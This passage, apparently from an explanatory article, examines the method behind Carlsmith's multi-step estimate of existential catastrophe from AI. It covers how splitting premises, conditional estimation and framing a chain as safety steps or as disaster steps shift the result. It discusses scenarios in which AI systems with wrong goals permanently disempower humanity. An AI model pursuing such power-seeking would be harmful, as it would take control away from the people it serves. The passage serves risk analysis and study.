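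| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Critics can use the chain to identify which step they dispute. The result is also sensitive to the probabilities assigned to each step, so changing the two 40% figures to 57% would be enough to double the original estimate. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

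A common objection to long chains is that they push the product down. Few people like to call any step nearly certain, so each extra step tends to lower the product even when it should barely change it. Suppose Carlsmith had split his third premise in two. To stay consistent, he would have had to assign each half about 63%, since 0.63 × 0.63 is roughly 0.40. If he had cautiously assigned each half 50%, the final answer would have dropped from 5.1% to 3.2% without any new argument.

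People can also forget what they have already assumed when they estimate the probability of a later premise. By the fifth premise, AI systems have done enormous damage despite efforts to prevent it. That is strong evidence that the systems are capable and the safeguards poor, so the chance of losing control altogether should be much higher than it looks today. A person who answers from today's point of view will choose probabilities that are too low, and multiplying them will underestimate the overall risk.

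Multiplying the probabilities doesn't itself bias the result. If Carlsmith's first five figures were each ten percentage points too low and the last should be 99%, the result would be 12.5%. If all six were ten points too high, it would be 1.6%. The remedy for bad inputs is to estimate the probability of each step assuming all the earlier ones hold, as Carlsmith set out to do, and to check the product against a direct estimate.

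The estimate also depends on whether the chain lists the steps to disaster or the steps to safety. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the 2023 argument, the worried experts began their own case with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right". If five safeguards each have an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, there is only a 33% chance that all five hold. Treating any failure as fatal then gives a 67% risk. A safety chain needs the same care as a disaster chain, because one failure may leave other ways to recover. The sceptics in that project tended to distrust arguments with many steps, which is understandable if the same method can give 5% or 67%.

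A disaster chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* notes that Carlsmith's estimate covers only one type of scenario and only the years before 2070. The 2020 survey gives a rough idea of how much the other routes might add. Its first three explanations, all of which involve AI systems with the wrong goals, made up about half of the total. If Carlsmith's 5% covered that half, the full risk by 2070 would be around 10%. This calculation is crude because it applies one group's shares to another person's estimate, but leaving out the other routes would amount to giving them a probability of zero.
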